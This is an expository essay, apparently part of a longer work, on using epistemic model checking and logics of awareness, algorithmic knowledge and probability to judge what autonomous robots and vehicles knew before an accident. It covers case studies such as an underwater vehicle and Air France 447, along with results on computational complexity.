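Suppose the modeller never considers that the sensor might stick, so only states A and B remain. "The crossing is clear" is false in B, the robot can tell B from A, and the algorithm returns A. Although the robot, its program and its reading are the same as before, the robot now knows that the crossing is clear when it reads "clear", and □ (enter → K clear) passes.

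The reason, as *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) points out, is that whether an agent knows something depends on the set of all possible runs as well as the run that actually happened, so changing the set can change what the agent knows. In this example an investigator would probably notice the mistake, because the accident is impossible in the smaller model. The investigator would find it much harder to notice that the model lacked a possibility that played no part in the accident but that the robot could not rule out.

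Adding possibilities has the opposite effect. If the sensor might, very rarely, mistake a plastic bag for a person, then the robot no longer knows that someone is there when it reads "person". One reachable state with the same reading and no person is enough, however improbable that state is. A manufacturer could therefore show that its robot didn't know of a danger by adding one far-fetched fault to the model.

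It is better to put such assumptions in the formula, where readers can see them. Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio, in *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems*, use an operator for what an agent knows on the assumption that some component is working correctly. For the crossing robot this amounts to

K (sensor works → clear)

which is true in the full model whenever the robot reads "clear". The robot knows that *if* its sensor works, the crossing is clear. This seems to be the most accurate description of its position, and it is neither the flattering verdict of the small model nor the harsh verdict of the large one.

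Raimondi and colleagues were mainly interested in a related question, which is whether anything watching a system could detect its faults. They express this as a formula about a "diagnoser", an agent that sees only the system's commands and outputs:

□ (K faulty ∨ K not faulty)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the formula requires the diagnoser always to know whether there is a fault. The formula was tested on an example circuit of seven circuit breakers and four lights from a health-monitoring system developed at NASA. One diagnoser could see the output of the power source and another could see the lights. The formula was false even when the two diagnosers pooled what they knew, because they could not distinguish a breaker that was properly off from a broken one.

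The crossing robot fails the same test because it cannot tell from a reading of "clear" whether its sensor is stuck. An investigator who finds this failure after an accident can conclude that no program could have detected the fault from those readings, and that the designers needed to provide another source of information.

### How much the agent remembers

So far the robot has used only its current reading. It might also have a clock, or remember earlier readings, and then it could tell more situations apart. MCK lets its user choose between several assumptions, called views:

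| View | Two moments look the same to the agent if |
|---|---|
| Current observation | it observes the same thing at both |
| Observation and clock | it observes the same thing at both, and the time is the same |
| Full history | its whole sequence of observations so far is the same |
| Full history without a clock | the sequences are the same once repeats in a row are merged |

The choice can reverse a verdict. In *MCK*, Gammie and van der Meyden (2004) describe a robot that starts at position 0 in a corridor and moves forward one position at each step. Its sensor reports its position but may be wrong by one in either direction. The robot should stop in the target zone, which is positions 2 to 4, and its program stops it as soon as the sensor reads 3 or more. They ask whether the sensor reads 3 or more exactly when the robot knows that it is in the target zone.

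It is, if the robot uses only the current observation. A reading of 3 means that the robot is at position 2 or beyond. It can't have passed 4, because at 4 the sensor reads at least 3 and the robot would have stopped. With a reading of 2, it could still be at position 1. The answer changes if the robot uses the full history, or even just a clock. After two steps it has moved exactly twice and must be at position 2, so it knows that it is in the zone even if the sensor reads 1.

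In another version the robot sometimes fails to move, so it can't work out its position by counting. MCK found that the condition was exact after two steps but not after three, probably because a robot with only a clock doesn't remember earlier readings. If the sensor reads 3 at the second step, the robot stops at position 2. If the sensor then reads 1 at the third step, the robot can no longer be sure where it is, although a robot that remembered the earlier reading would still know.

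Memory matters at the crossing too. Suppose that the sensor either works all day or is stuck all day. The robot reads "person", waits, and then reads "clear". On the current observation it still doesn't know that the crossing is clear. With the full history it does, because a stuck sensor could never have read "person". (If the sensor can become stuck while the robot is waiting, this knowledge disappears again.)

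Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden recommend using the full history where security is at stake, because it gives the most information an agent could extract from its observations, and a spy might keep everything. It can be unfair when investigating what an agent knew. If the robot discards each reading when the next arrives, a full-history analysis credits it with information it no longer had when it made its choice. A fair analysis assumes that the agent remembers exactly what its program keeps. The modeller can represent this by including the remembered readings in the agent's local state, as Raimondi and colleagues suggest for MCMAS, which originally supported only current observations.

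*Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu, 2020) later extended MCMAS to agents that remember a fixed number of past states. In its example, two trains share a tunnel, and a train gives up its request to enter after waiting three steps. How much a train remembers affects whether the model checker finds that it can wait three steps and still enter the tunnel later. With a window of five states, the train can remember how long it has waited.

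### What a submarine's mission control knows

The most substantial test of these methods on a real vehicle comes from Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*. The vehicle, Autosub6000, is an unmanned submarine that surveys the seafloor at depths of several thousand metres. It has spent 24 hours under Arctic sea ice and travelled 30 kilometres under an Antarctic ice shelf, out of contact with its ship and with no hope of rescue, so its own subsystems have to detect faults and respond.

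The team first built a 15,000-line model of the submarine in Simulink and Stateflow, standard industrial tools for designing control systems, by studying its design and consulting its engineers. A compiler then translated the model into 27 agents in MCMAS's input language. Most of the agents represented subsystems, such as mission control, the echosounder that detects obstacles ahead, the obstacle-avoidance strategy and the battery monitor. Others represented the environment and a human watching from the ship.

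A second compiler then added 13 faults, which the team had chosen with the engineers. Each fault has an agent of its own that switches it on, at random or at set times, and while it is off the subsystem behaves as designed. The model therefore contains both healthy and faulty runs. This is essential for formulas about knowledge, because if every run had contained a fault, every agent would trivially have known that there was one. (Some of the "faults" are simply events that the submarine must respond to, such as the echosounder detecting an object.)

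The resulting model had about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ reachable states, out of 6.2 × 10²⁷ possible ones. MCMAS checked 85 formulas on it in just under two hours, using about 203 megabytes of memory. It could do this because it represents large sets of states by compact formulas instead of listing them one by one.

One of the simpler formulas concerns a state called the first mission termination exception, in which mission control ends the mission early. MCMAS confirmed that mission control always reaches this state if the battery is low and the submarine doesn't look faulty to the human observer. The more interesting formula concerns what mission control knows once it is there. In simplified notation, with ∧ for "and", it is

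□ (terminated → K(*f*₁ ∨ *f*₂ ∨ *f*₃ ∨ *f*₄ ∨ *f*₅) ∧ ¬K*f*₁ ∧ ¬K*f*₂ ∧ ¬K*f*₃ ∧ ¬K*f*₄ ∧ ¬K*f*₅)

K refers to mission control, and each *f* means that a particular fault is occurring or has occurred. The first, *f*₁, is a low battery. The others are failures of obstacle avoidance: the manoeuvre has gone on too long, the submarine has retreated too many times, position control is receiving no instructions, or the submarine has failed to avoid an obstacle.

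MCMAS found the formula true, so whenever mission control has ended the mission in this way, it knows that at least one of the five faults has occurred, but not which. Suppose, for example, that mission control's local state is the same in only two reachable states. In one, the only fault is a low battery. In the other, the only fault is that the avoidance manoeuvre has gone on for too long. A fault has occurred in both states, but not the same one.

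Lomuscio and colleagues tested MCMAS on a puzzle with the same pattern, in which dining cryptographers learn that one of them paid the bill but not which one. The procedure withholds the payer's identity deliberately, to protect their privacy, whereas on the submarine the same kind of ignorance limits what mission control can diagnose.

Ezekiel and colleagues take the result as evidence that mission control can diagnose low power or an avoidance failure. That is right for the five faults taken together, but the knowledge involved is thin, like the knowledge of smoke in an alarm that never gives a false alarm. The termination state is one of mission control's own states. If mission control enters it only after one of the five faults, then being in that state counts as knowing that a fault has occurred, even if mission control stores nothing else about faults.

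Suppose that mission control responded by sending the submarine to its ship at full speed, and that the submarine ran out of power on the way and was lost. Whether mission control knew of the danger would depend on which faults made full speed dangerous. If all five faults did, mission control knew that full speed was dangerous, without knowing why. If only a low battery did, mission control didn't know that full speed was dangerous, but couldn't rule it out either. In both cases mission control knew that something was wrong, so an investigator needs to say exactly what it knew.

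It also matters whose knowledge we mean. The battery monitor presumably knew the battery was low. Logicians call what a group of agents would know if they pooled their information "distributed knowledge", and in that sense the submarine as a whole knew. But if mission control made the decision and never received the information, the information could not have affected the choice.

Several of the team's other formulas test whether information reaches the subsystems that need it. For example, MCMAS confirmed that whenever the echosounder knows that it has detected an object, the avoidance strategy eventually knows that either the echosounder has detected an object or the submarine has reached its limits for both ice clearance and altitude. The same information then reaches the timer and the other subsystems involved in avoidance. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the formula could be true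 even if the avoidance strategy learned this only after a collision. The formula therefore doesn't establish what the strategy knew when it chose a course.

The checks exposed some bugs, but these were in the researchers' model, which they then corrected. The results also depend on the list of 13 faults. A fault missing from that list can't occur in any of the model's runs, so every agent in the model "knows" that it hasn't occurred, just as the crossing robot "knew" that its sensor wasn't stuck.

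### Credit for every consequence

Even with a perfect model, K has a serious problem. An agent that knows a statement also knows everything that follows from it, whether or not it has worked any of this out, because whatever follows from a statement is true in every situation where that statement is true. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, calls this the problem of logical omniscience. The problem extends to statements that are true by logic alone, so every agent knows every theorem, however long the proof.

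An encrypted message is an extreme case. Suppose a robot receives an encrypted warning that a bridge is out. It can see the public key used to encrypt the warning but doesn't have the private key needed to read it. The encrypted text and the public key together determine what the message says, so the message is the same in every situation compatible with the robot's observations. The robot therefore "knows" what the message says, even though working it out in practice might take longer than the age of the universe. If the warnings in the model are always true, the robot also "knows" that the bridge is out.

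More ordinary cases are harder to dismiss. Suppose a robot has three facts in memory: sensors from a certain batch stick in freezing weather, its own sensor comes from that batch, and the temperature is below zero. Under K, the robot knows that its sensor may be stuck. A person with the same facts in mind would probably draw that conclusion, and we might blame them if they didn't. But the robot may have no code that combines the facts, or no time to run it. Bozzano et al. draw a similar contrast between diagnosis systems, which can use powerful computers and inspect a system after it has failed, and onboard fault detectors, which have tight limits on time and computing power. An investigator with a model checker is in a position like the diagnosis system's, with more time and computing power than the agent had.

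Weakening K slightly, so that an agent knows only the obvious consequences of what it already knows, doesn't solve the problem. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so an agent that always took the next step would finish every proof. Logics of awareness and of algorithmic knowledge, which count only what an agent is aware of or can compute, are more promising.

Defenders of K can answer that it was never meant to describe how an agent thinks. *A Lazy Approach to Temporal Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Gario and Tonetta) describes one such logic as modelling what a reasoner can infer from the available observations. This is useful for checking that a protocol keeps a secret, because it is safer to overestimate what an eavesdropper can work out. But when deciding whether an agent knowingly caused harm, the same overestimate could lead us to blame an agent for ignoring something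 it had never worked out.

This makes negative results more useful than positive ones. If the model is adequate and the crossing robot doesn't know, in the sense of K, that someone is there, then it couldn't have worked this out from the same observations with any amount of extra computing. If it does know in this sense, an investigator still has to find out whether the program ever inferred that someone was there.

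## When the stored belief and the available knowledge disagree

The crossing robot that hit someone believed `clear` when it entered, but did not know that the crossing was clear. The program had stored `clear` as a certain belief even though the reading left some doubt.

This is a disagreement about safety, but an agent's beliefs and its available knowledge can also disagree about danger. A program may store a belief that a danger exists when the observations don't establish it, or lack that belief when they do.

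### Four combinations

Let "the danger" be that someone is at the crossing, so that a robot that enters will hit them. There are four possible combinations of stored belief and available knowledge:

| Stored belief in the danger? | Available knowledge of it? | Example | Closest legal grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The sensor, which never reports a person wrongly, reads "person". The robot stores `person` and enters because it is late. | Knowledge |
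| No | Yes | The same sensor reads "person", but the robot hasn't updated its beliefs and still stores `clear`. | Negligence |
| Yes | No | The sensor reads "person" but sometimes mistakes a plastic bag for one. The robot stores `person` and enters. | Knowledge or recklessness |
| No | No | A stuck sensor reads "clear". The robot stores `clear` and enters. | None, or negligence |

Suppose the late robot has a plan to sound its horn and drive on if it believes `person` and is behind schedule. The robot holds that belief and the plan uses it, the robot could have waited, and a collision is practically certain. This closely resembles acting knowingly, except that the robot did not weigh lateness against injury, as a human driver doing the same thing would have. It applied a judgment that a programmer had made, perhaps years earlier.

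The robot with the outdated belief resembles a negligent driver, since it had the information and a more careful agent would have used it. But the resemblance depends on how easy the information was to use. The robot that received an encrypted warning about a bridge also had knowledge available that it hadn't stored as a belief, and nobody would call it negligent for failing to break the encryption.

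If the robot believes there is a person but can't rule out a plastic bag, its lack of knowledge is no excuse, because the legal grades depend on what the defendant was aware of, and awareness of a high probability can be enough. An agent can therefore act with knowledge of the risk without having available knowledge, in the strict sense, that anyone is there. The comparison with a person fails when the belief has no basis, because a robot with a bug that makes it store `person` permanently would "knowingly" take a risk at every empty crossing.

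The robot in the original accident had neither the belief nor the knowledge. If its sensor almost never sticks, this was simply an accident, but if the sensor sticks every other day, somebody was probably negligent. The table can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include how likely the danger was.

An investigator can also unknowingly rule out some combinations by assumption. Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, analyses the crash of Air France 447, an airliner that stalled on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice probably blocked a speed sensor, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach's logic assumes as an axiom that a pilot can carry out an action only if he believes it is safe. It follows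 that the pilot lacked information his action required and didn't realise it. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe this condition as increasingly common in aviation.

That may well be what happened. But under this axiom, no agent can believe that an action is dangerous and take it anyway, so every unsafe action becomes evidence of a mistaken belief. By the same reasoning, we would conclude that the late robot must have believed the crossing was clear.

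### Awareness and algorithmic knowledge

Logicians have developed several ways to describe an agent that has information but doesn't use it. In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a logic of awareness, which Halpern and Pucella compare with its main rivals in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. In this logic, the agent has a list in each state of the statements it is aware of. It explicitly knows a statement if the statement is on the list and is part of its available knowledge, meaning that it is true in every situation the agent considers possible.

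The simplest kind of list contains every statement that uses only terms the agent has. The crossing robot has terms for "clear" and "person" but none for its sensor, so it doesn't explicitly know that if its sensor works, the crossing is clear, even though it has this as available knowledge. That seems right. However, the robot still explicitly knows that it can't rule out a person, since this statement uses only the term "person". To avoid this result, a modeller would have to take that statement off the list and justify doing so. As Halpern and Pucella point out, anyone who uses awareness has to explain where the list comes from. For a BDI agent, it could come from the program's source code.

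Awareness also doesn't help when an agent has all the right terms but hasn't combined them, like the robot that could have worked out from three stored facts that its sensor might stick in freezing weather. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) presents a stricter logic in which an agent can be aware of a statement and have available knowledge of it without explicitly knowing it. Even in this logic, an agent that is aware of every proposition explicitly knows everything it has available knowledge of.

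Algorithmic knowledge addresses this problem by giving the agent a procedure for working out what it knows. Given a statement, the procedure answers "Yes", "No" or "?". In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005), the operator K still stands for available knowledge, and a second operator, X, is true of a statement when the procedure answers "Yes". If the robot in freezing weather has no rule for combining its three facts, its procedure answers "?", so the robot doesn't know in the sense of X that its sensor may stick. It also doesn't know, in this sense, what the encrypted warning says if the procedure can decrypt messages only with keys that the robot holds.

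The procedure may also be wrong. The crossing robot's procedure answers "Yes" to "is the crossing clear?" whenever the reading is "clear", so at the moment of the accident

X clear ∧ ¬K clear

was true. This puts both verdicts on the robot in a single formula. Halpern and Pucella call a procedure *sound* if it answers "Yes" only when the agent has available knowledge of the statement, and "No" only when it doesn't. The robot's procedure is not sound. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* describes a version in which the procedure applies the agent's own rules of deduction to its observations, which is close to how a BDI agent derives beliefs.

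An investigator should be careful with X because it is true whenever the procedure *would* answer "Yes" if run, even if the program didn't run it before acting. The logic also treats "No" and "?" alike, as a lack of knowledge, although "No" means that the procedure has established that the agent doesn't know and "?" means that it couldn't determine whether the agent knows. A robot whose procedure has answered "No" to "is the crossing clear?" has in effect been warned, so if it enters anyway, it is more like a reckless driver than a negligent one.

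### Designing an agent not to know

A manufacturer that wants to claim its robot never knowingly hit anyone might keep the sensor but delete the code that stores `person`. The robot would then fail the earlier check that the percept `person` always leads to the belief `person`.

The robot could instead remove the sensor. It would then have neither the belief nor the knowledge, just like a robot that had a genuine accident. Halpern and Pucella note that an agent unaware of a proposition cannot contemplate a world in which it is true. A model built from the agent's own point of view wouldn't contain the proposition at all. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2023) similarly says that Fagin and Halpern's models are best interpreted from the perspective of an outside modeller. An investigator who reconstructs only what the robot believed and observed will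 therefore miss that it removed the sensor. To find this, the investigator would need to put the sensor back into the model and see what the robot would have known.

An agent might also avoid information itself. For example, the robot might leave off a camera that it could have switched on before crossing. This is presumably deliberate ignorance only if the robot suspects that someone may well be there, and that suspicion is itself a stored belief. If the robot uses that belief in deciding to leave the camera off, it may already meet all the conditions for knowing the risk, in which case the investigator needs no special doctrine of wilful blindness.

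*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* covers an intermediate case. It extends Fagin and Halpern's logic so that an agent can know it is unaware of something without knowing what. A robot could permanently store the belief that there are hazards it has no terms for. That belief would be true of nearly every robot at nearly every crossing, so holding it can't by itself make each crossing a knowing risk. It would matter more if the robot could act on it, such as by asking a human for help in an unfamiliar place.

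### Rakow's car

Awareness mainly describes which truths an agent has missed. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) models how an agent forms beliefs, including false ones. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) A belief here is a set of alternative realities. Each reality consists of a possible world, which includes how things could develop, and the states in that world that the agent may now be in. A *belief formation function* takes everything the agent has observed so far, its built-in assumptions, and anything it has learned from trusted sources, and returns one of these sets. Unlike with K, the set need not include the real world.

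In Rakow's example, a self-driving car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the other car is fast, it will have passed before the turn, and turning is safe. If it is slow, the two will collide. The self-driving car can't observe the other car's type, but it can see its colour, and it correctly assumes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. However, its sensor swaps the two colours when the other car is two or more squares away.

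Now a slow blue car approaches. The self-driving car sees it as red, believes that it is fast, and expects to turn. As the cars get closer, the sensor shows blue, so the self-driving car revises its belief and drives straight on. The false belief did no harm because the car corrected it before it had to decide. A report that "the car believed the turn was safe" would be accurate for the moment before the choice, but the car no longer believed this when it chose.

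Rakow then makes the fault permanent, so that the sensor always swaps the colours. If the car trusts its sensor and acts on its beliefs, it will see a slow blue car as red, believe the other car is fast, turn, and crash. Its stored belief was that turning was safe. But in this model the sensor reads "red" only when the other car is blue and therefore slow, so by the definition of K, the car *knew* from its available knowledge that turning would cause a crash. It would be absurd to call this a knowing choice, since the car had no reason to read its sensor backwards.

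A designer could prevent crashes with the same sensor by programming the car to do the reverse of what its beliefs recommend. The car would then turn only when it believed that the other car was slow, and each time it would believe that it was about to cause a collision. Rakow doesn't count this as an autonomous decision, because the action doesn't follow from the content of the car's beliefs. A check that "whenever the car turns, it believes that turning is safe" would fail this car even though it never crashes, and would pass the car that acts on its beliefs and does crash.

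Rakow's main theorem concerns cars that do act on their beliefs. The designer supplies a model of the surroundings, a ranked list of goals, the things the car can observe, its assumptions, and a finite set of beliefs it can hold. Rakow proves that an algorithm can decide whether some belief formation function, consistent with the assumptions, would let the car achieve its goals down to a given rank by always doing what its current beliefs recommend. The function must also let the car do at least as well as any strategy based directly on the same observations. If such a function exists, an algorithm can construct it.

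This is useful to a designer who is still choosing sensors. It is less useful after an accident, when the car already has a belief formation function and the question is what that function produced. The construction in the proof first finds an action that works for each history of observations, then assigns a belief that would lead the car to choose that action. The belief must agree with the car's assumptions, but it need not be true. A car built this way could therefore behave well because of false beliefs, and its log of beliefs would be poor evidence of what it had seen.

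### How much risk was left

The crossing robot stores `clear` regardless of how reliable its sensor is. Suppose again that someone is at the crossing 10% of the time, but that the sensor is stuck, independently, 2% of the time. By the same calculation as before, the probability that someone is there after a "clear" reading is

(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.2%. If the sensor is stuck half the time, the answer is

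(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3%. A robot that entered ten times a day would hit someone every six or seven weeks on average with the better sensor, and every two days with the worse one. Yet its stored belief is the same in both cases.

In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella separate the evidence that an answer provides from the probability that the answer is right. An answer's evidence for a hypothesis is its probability if that hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. A reading of "clear" from the better sensor gives a weight of 1/(1 + 0.02), or about 0.98, to the crossing being empty. The same reading from the worse sensor gives 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. These weights don't depend on how often the crossing is occupied, but the risk that it is occupied despite a "clear" reading does. At a crossing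 that is occupied half the time, even the better sensor leaves a risk of about 2%. A manufacturer therefore can't determine the risk at a particular crossing by testing the sensor alone.

### Whose probabilities, and whose threshold

The crossing robot has no probabilities of its own, so somebody has to supply them. *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic* (Chen, Primiero and colleagues, 2015) offers a way to avoid this by defining an agent's degree of belief in a statement as the share of the situations it can't tell apart in which the statement is true. When the crossing robot reads "clear", there are three such situations and one of them contains a person, so its degree of belief in a person is one third. This would be the same for either sensor. If the modeller split "stuck" into "stuck with ice" and "stuck with dirt", there would be five situations, two of them with a person,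 and the degree of belief would rise to two fifths.

Chen and colleagues applied this method to a model of Air France 447 because the pilots didn't know the failure rates of their instruments. They found 25 states, out of about 160,000 reachable ones, in which the aircraft is stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is below 5%. In five of these, the degree of belief is below 1.5%, the speed sensor is faulty, the nose is up, and the aircraft is flying so slowly that the stall warning has switched itself off. Chen and colleagues don't present the model as an accurate reconstruction. The model is a good way to find situations in which the instruments would mislead a pilot, but its percentages come from counting states and don't measure how worried the pilot was or ought to have been.

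Another method from the same researchers uses real probabilities, for agents that can't tell how much time has passed. It also requires a number, β, that sets the weight given to later moments. In their example, a machine has a 10% chance of breaking at each step and then stays broken, but the agent can't see whether it has broken. The agent's degree of belief that the machine is broken is 0.1β/(1 − 0.9β). This is 9% if β is 0.5 and 91% if β is 0.99, so the verdict can depend on the choice of β.

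Termine, Antonucci and colleagues object that methods of this kind require someone to specify every probability exactly, and propose using imprecise probabilities instead. If we know only that the robot's sensor is stuck between 2% and 50% of the time, we can conclude only that the risk was between 0.2% and 5.3%. This range is less satisfying than a single figure, but it reflects what is known more accurately.

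Even when good figures exist, the agent may not have had them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss a driver who has drunk several beers, thinks an accident unlikely, and runs someone over, and a doctor who sincerely believes a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read its warning. They do not want to use either person's own estimate. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had, meaning those he would have had after reading the warning.

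It seems best to calculate the risk twice, once from what the agent believed and once from what it should have believed. The first estimate shows whether the agent consciously took a risk, which recklessness requires, while the second matters for negligence. The crossing robot treats "clear" as certain, so it estimates the risk as zero. An estimate based on its manufacturer's repair records might be 5.3%. If the manufacturer had those records and never used them in the design, it is responsible for the difference between the two figures.

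Someone also has to decide how much risk is too much. The legal phrase "substantial and unjustifiable" contains no number, and Chen and colleagues leave the cut-off to each application. Under one simple rule, the robot may enter only if the probability of hitting someone, multiplied by the harm of doing so, is less than the harm of waiting. If hitting someone is a million times as bad as waiting, the limit is one in a million, and the risk even with the better sensor is about 2,000 times that.

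If designers choose the threshold, they also choose what the robot believes. Suppose a robot does calculate the risk, and stores `clear` whenever the risk is below the threshold in its program. With a threshold of 6%, it will store `clear` after a "clear" reading from either sensor, and pass the check that it enters only when it believes the crossing is clear. With a threshold of 1%, the robot with the worse sensor will stay at the kerb. An investigator therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the robot's own program.

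### Degrees of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner combine probability, cost and the available alternatives in one number. To find how blameworthy an action *a* is for an outcome, they compare it with each alternative *a′*. Let δ be how much more likely the outcome is under *a* than under *a′*, or zero if it is no more likely. Let *c* be the extra cost of *a′*, or zero if it costs no more. The degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is

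δ × (*N* − *c*)/*N*

where *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger *N* is, the less the cost counts as an excuse. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

For the robot with the worse sensor, waiting would reduce the chance of hitting someone from 0.053 to zero. If waiting has a cost of 1 and *N* is 10, the blameworthiness of entering is 0.053 × 0.9, or about 0.047. For the robot with the better sensor, it is about 0.002. Cost matters much more in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but his blameworthiness can be close to zero because the alternative had such a high cost.

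This is a clear improvement on a bare verdict about belief, because it distinguishes the two sensors and accounts for whether the robot had a reasonable alternative. But *N* is largely a matter of judgement. If it were 2 instead of 10, the robot with the worse sensor would score 0.026, so two investigators could agree on every fact and still reach scores that differ by nearly a factor of two. The formula also leaves out how bad the outcome is. A 5% chance of denting a bollard gets the same score as a 5% chance of killing someone, if the alternatives cost the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that they are measuring blame *for a particular outcome*, and that a court can consider its severity separately.

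The formula is harder to defend when several agents cause harm together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each justifiably expects the others to overfish, his own restraint would hardly change anything, so his degree of blameworthiness is very low. Similarly, if ten delivery robots cross a footbridge that can hold only five, each correctly predicting that the other nine will cross, the bridge collapses. It would still have collapsed if any one robot had stayed off, so each robot has zero blameworthiness, even though it knew what would happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this kind of result disconcerting. They suggest treating the group as a single agent, which is highly blameworthy because it could have acted differently, and then dividing the blame among its members. They leave the method of dividing it to further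 research.

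## How the number of cases grows and how simplification changes the verdict

The crossing robot has four situations, few enough to check by hand. Most real agents have far more. Suppose an agent receives ten yes-or-no percepts at each step. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations at one step and 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences over three steps. At a thousand sequences a second, checking them all would take 12 days, and a fourth step would raise that to about 35 years. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion".

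A model checker often doesn't have to go through every sequence, because many sequences leave the system in the same state and it has to explore each state only once. That is how the largest satellite check stayed below 17,000 states. But the reduction depends on how little the agent remembers. If its program kept every percept, no two sequences would leave it in the same state, and the checker would again have to go through a billion sequences.

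### Why each state is expensive

Program model checking is slow even when there are few states. Dennis, Fisher and Webster measured where the time goes in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*. AJPF runs the agent's program on a virtual machine that runs on another virtual machine, and a single step between states can involve a lot of Java code. AJPF must also repeatedly check whether each belief named in the formula holds. They tested a "leader" agent that assigns positions to four satellites and waits for their replies. AJPF took 11 to 22 minutes to build the graph of the program's states, depending on the formula. SPIN, a long-established model checker, then took only 4 to 24 seconds to check the formula on that graph. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite a more extreme case, in which one property took 65 seconds in SPIN and nine hours in AJPF.

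Knowledge makes checking harder in a different way. A checker can test a stored belief by looking at one state, but to test knowledge it needs all the states that the agent can't tell apart from that one, and some of those may occur only in very different runs. So it can't confirm that the agent knew something in one run until it has explored the others.

If the agent remembers its full history, the checker must track the set of all states that the agent can't yet rule out. *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2019) gives the rule for updating this set: the new set contains every state that could follow one in the old set and that fits the new observation. For example, if the crossing robot's sensor either works all day or is stuck all day, the set starts as A, B, C and D. A reading of "person" leaves only B, where the sensor works and someone is there. By the next step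 that person may have left, so the candidates are A and B, and a reading of "clear" leaves A.

A model with *n* states has 2ⁿ such sets. The crossing has 16, but a model with 33 states, the size of the smallest satellite check, has about 8.6 billion. Many of these sets may never arise, but the checker generally can't determine which in advance. Deciding whether a human operator knows what the robot knows requires another layer of sets built from these sets.

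### What algorithms can and cannot decide

Complexity theory describes how fast the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow in the worst case. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, although the time may grow exponentially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A problem is non-elementary if no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of *n*, bounds the time needed to solve it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

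Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov proved the basic results for agents that remember their full history. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden later identified several easier cases in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*. All the results below concern finite models and formulas about single runs. The formulas may use "next" and, except where the table excludes it, "until", which can be used to define "always" and "eventually". A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

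| What the agents remember | What the formula may mention | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation, with or without a clock | Knowledge and common knowledge, any number of agents | PSPACE-complete |
| Full history | Knowledge of a single agent | PSPACE-complete |
| Full history, if agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once | Knowledge and common knowledge, any number of agents | PSPACE-complete |
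| Full history | Common knowledge, but not "until" | PSPACE-complete |
| Full history | Knowledge of two or more agents, but not common knowledge | Decidable, but non-elementary |
| Full history | Common knowledge among two or more agents, with "until" | Undecidable |

*The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* makes the non-elementary case more precise. The memory needed depends on a formula's depth, which increases each time the formula switches from one agent's knowledge to another's. "The robot knows" has depth 1, and "the operator knows that the robot knows" has depth 2. For formulas of depth at most *k*, the problem is (*k* − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete. Depth 1 is enough for an investigator who asks only what one robot knew, and it needs polynomial memory. Depth 2 needs exponential memory, and each further level adds another exponential.

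Even the PSPACE results offer limited reassurance, because they measure complexity against the number of states, which may grow exponentially with the number of variables. Engelhardt and colleagues also point out that formulas tend to be short and models huge, so the practical concern is how the difficulty of checking a fixed formula grows with the model. The time grows linearly if the formula has no knowledge operators, but some fixed formulas are already PSPACE-hard to check with knowledge and full history.

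Adding probability can make the problem undecidable. In *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, van der Meyden and Patra (2015) consider a single agent that remembers its full history, in a finite model where every probability is given. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether the agent's probability for a plain fact, such as "someone is at the crossing", can ever rise above a given threshold. Whether the agent can ever *know* the fact is still decidable, in PSPACE. Their proof treats a sequence of observations as a word fed into a machine that moves at random. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can always decide whether some word gives such a machine a chance of accepting above a threshold.

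Giving the agent a weaker memory makes verification only partly easier. If the agent has just its current observation and a clock, deciding whether the probability it assigns ever *equals* a given value is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which is to decide whether a number sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. Mathematicians posed that problem in the 1930s and still hadn't solved it in 2015. Van der Meyden and Patra also proved two extensions undecidable. One lets formulas add and multiply probabilities from different moments, and is undecidable even for one fixed model with four states. The other lets formulas quantify over sets of moments inside a statement about probability, which is enough to express full-history recall.

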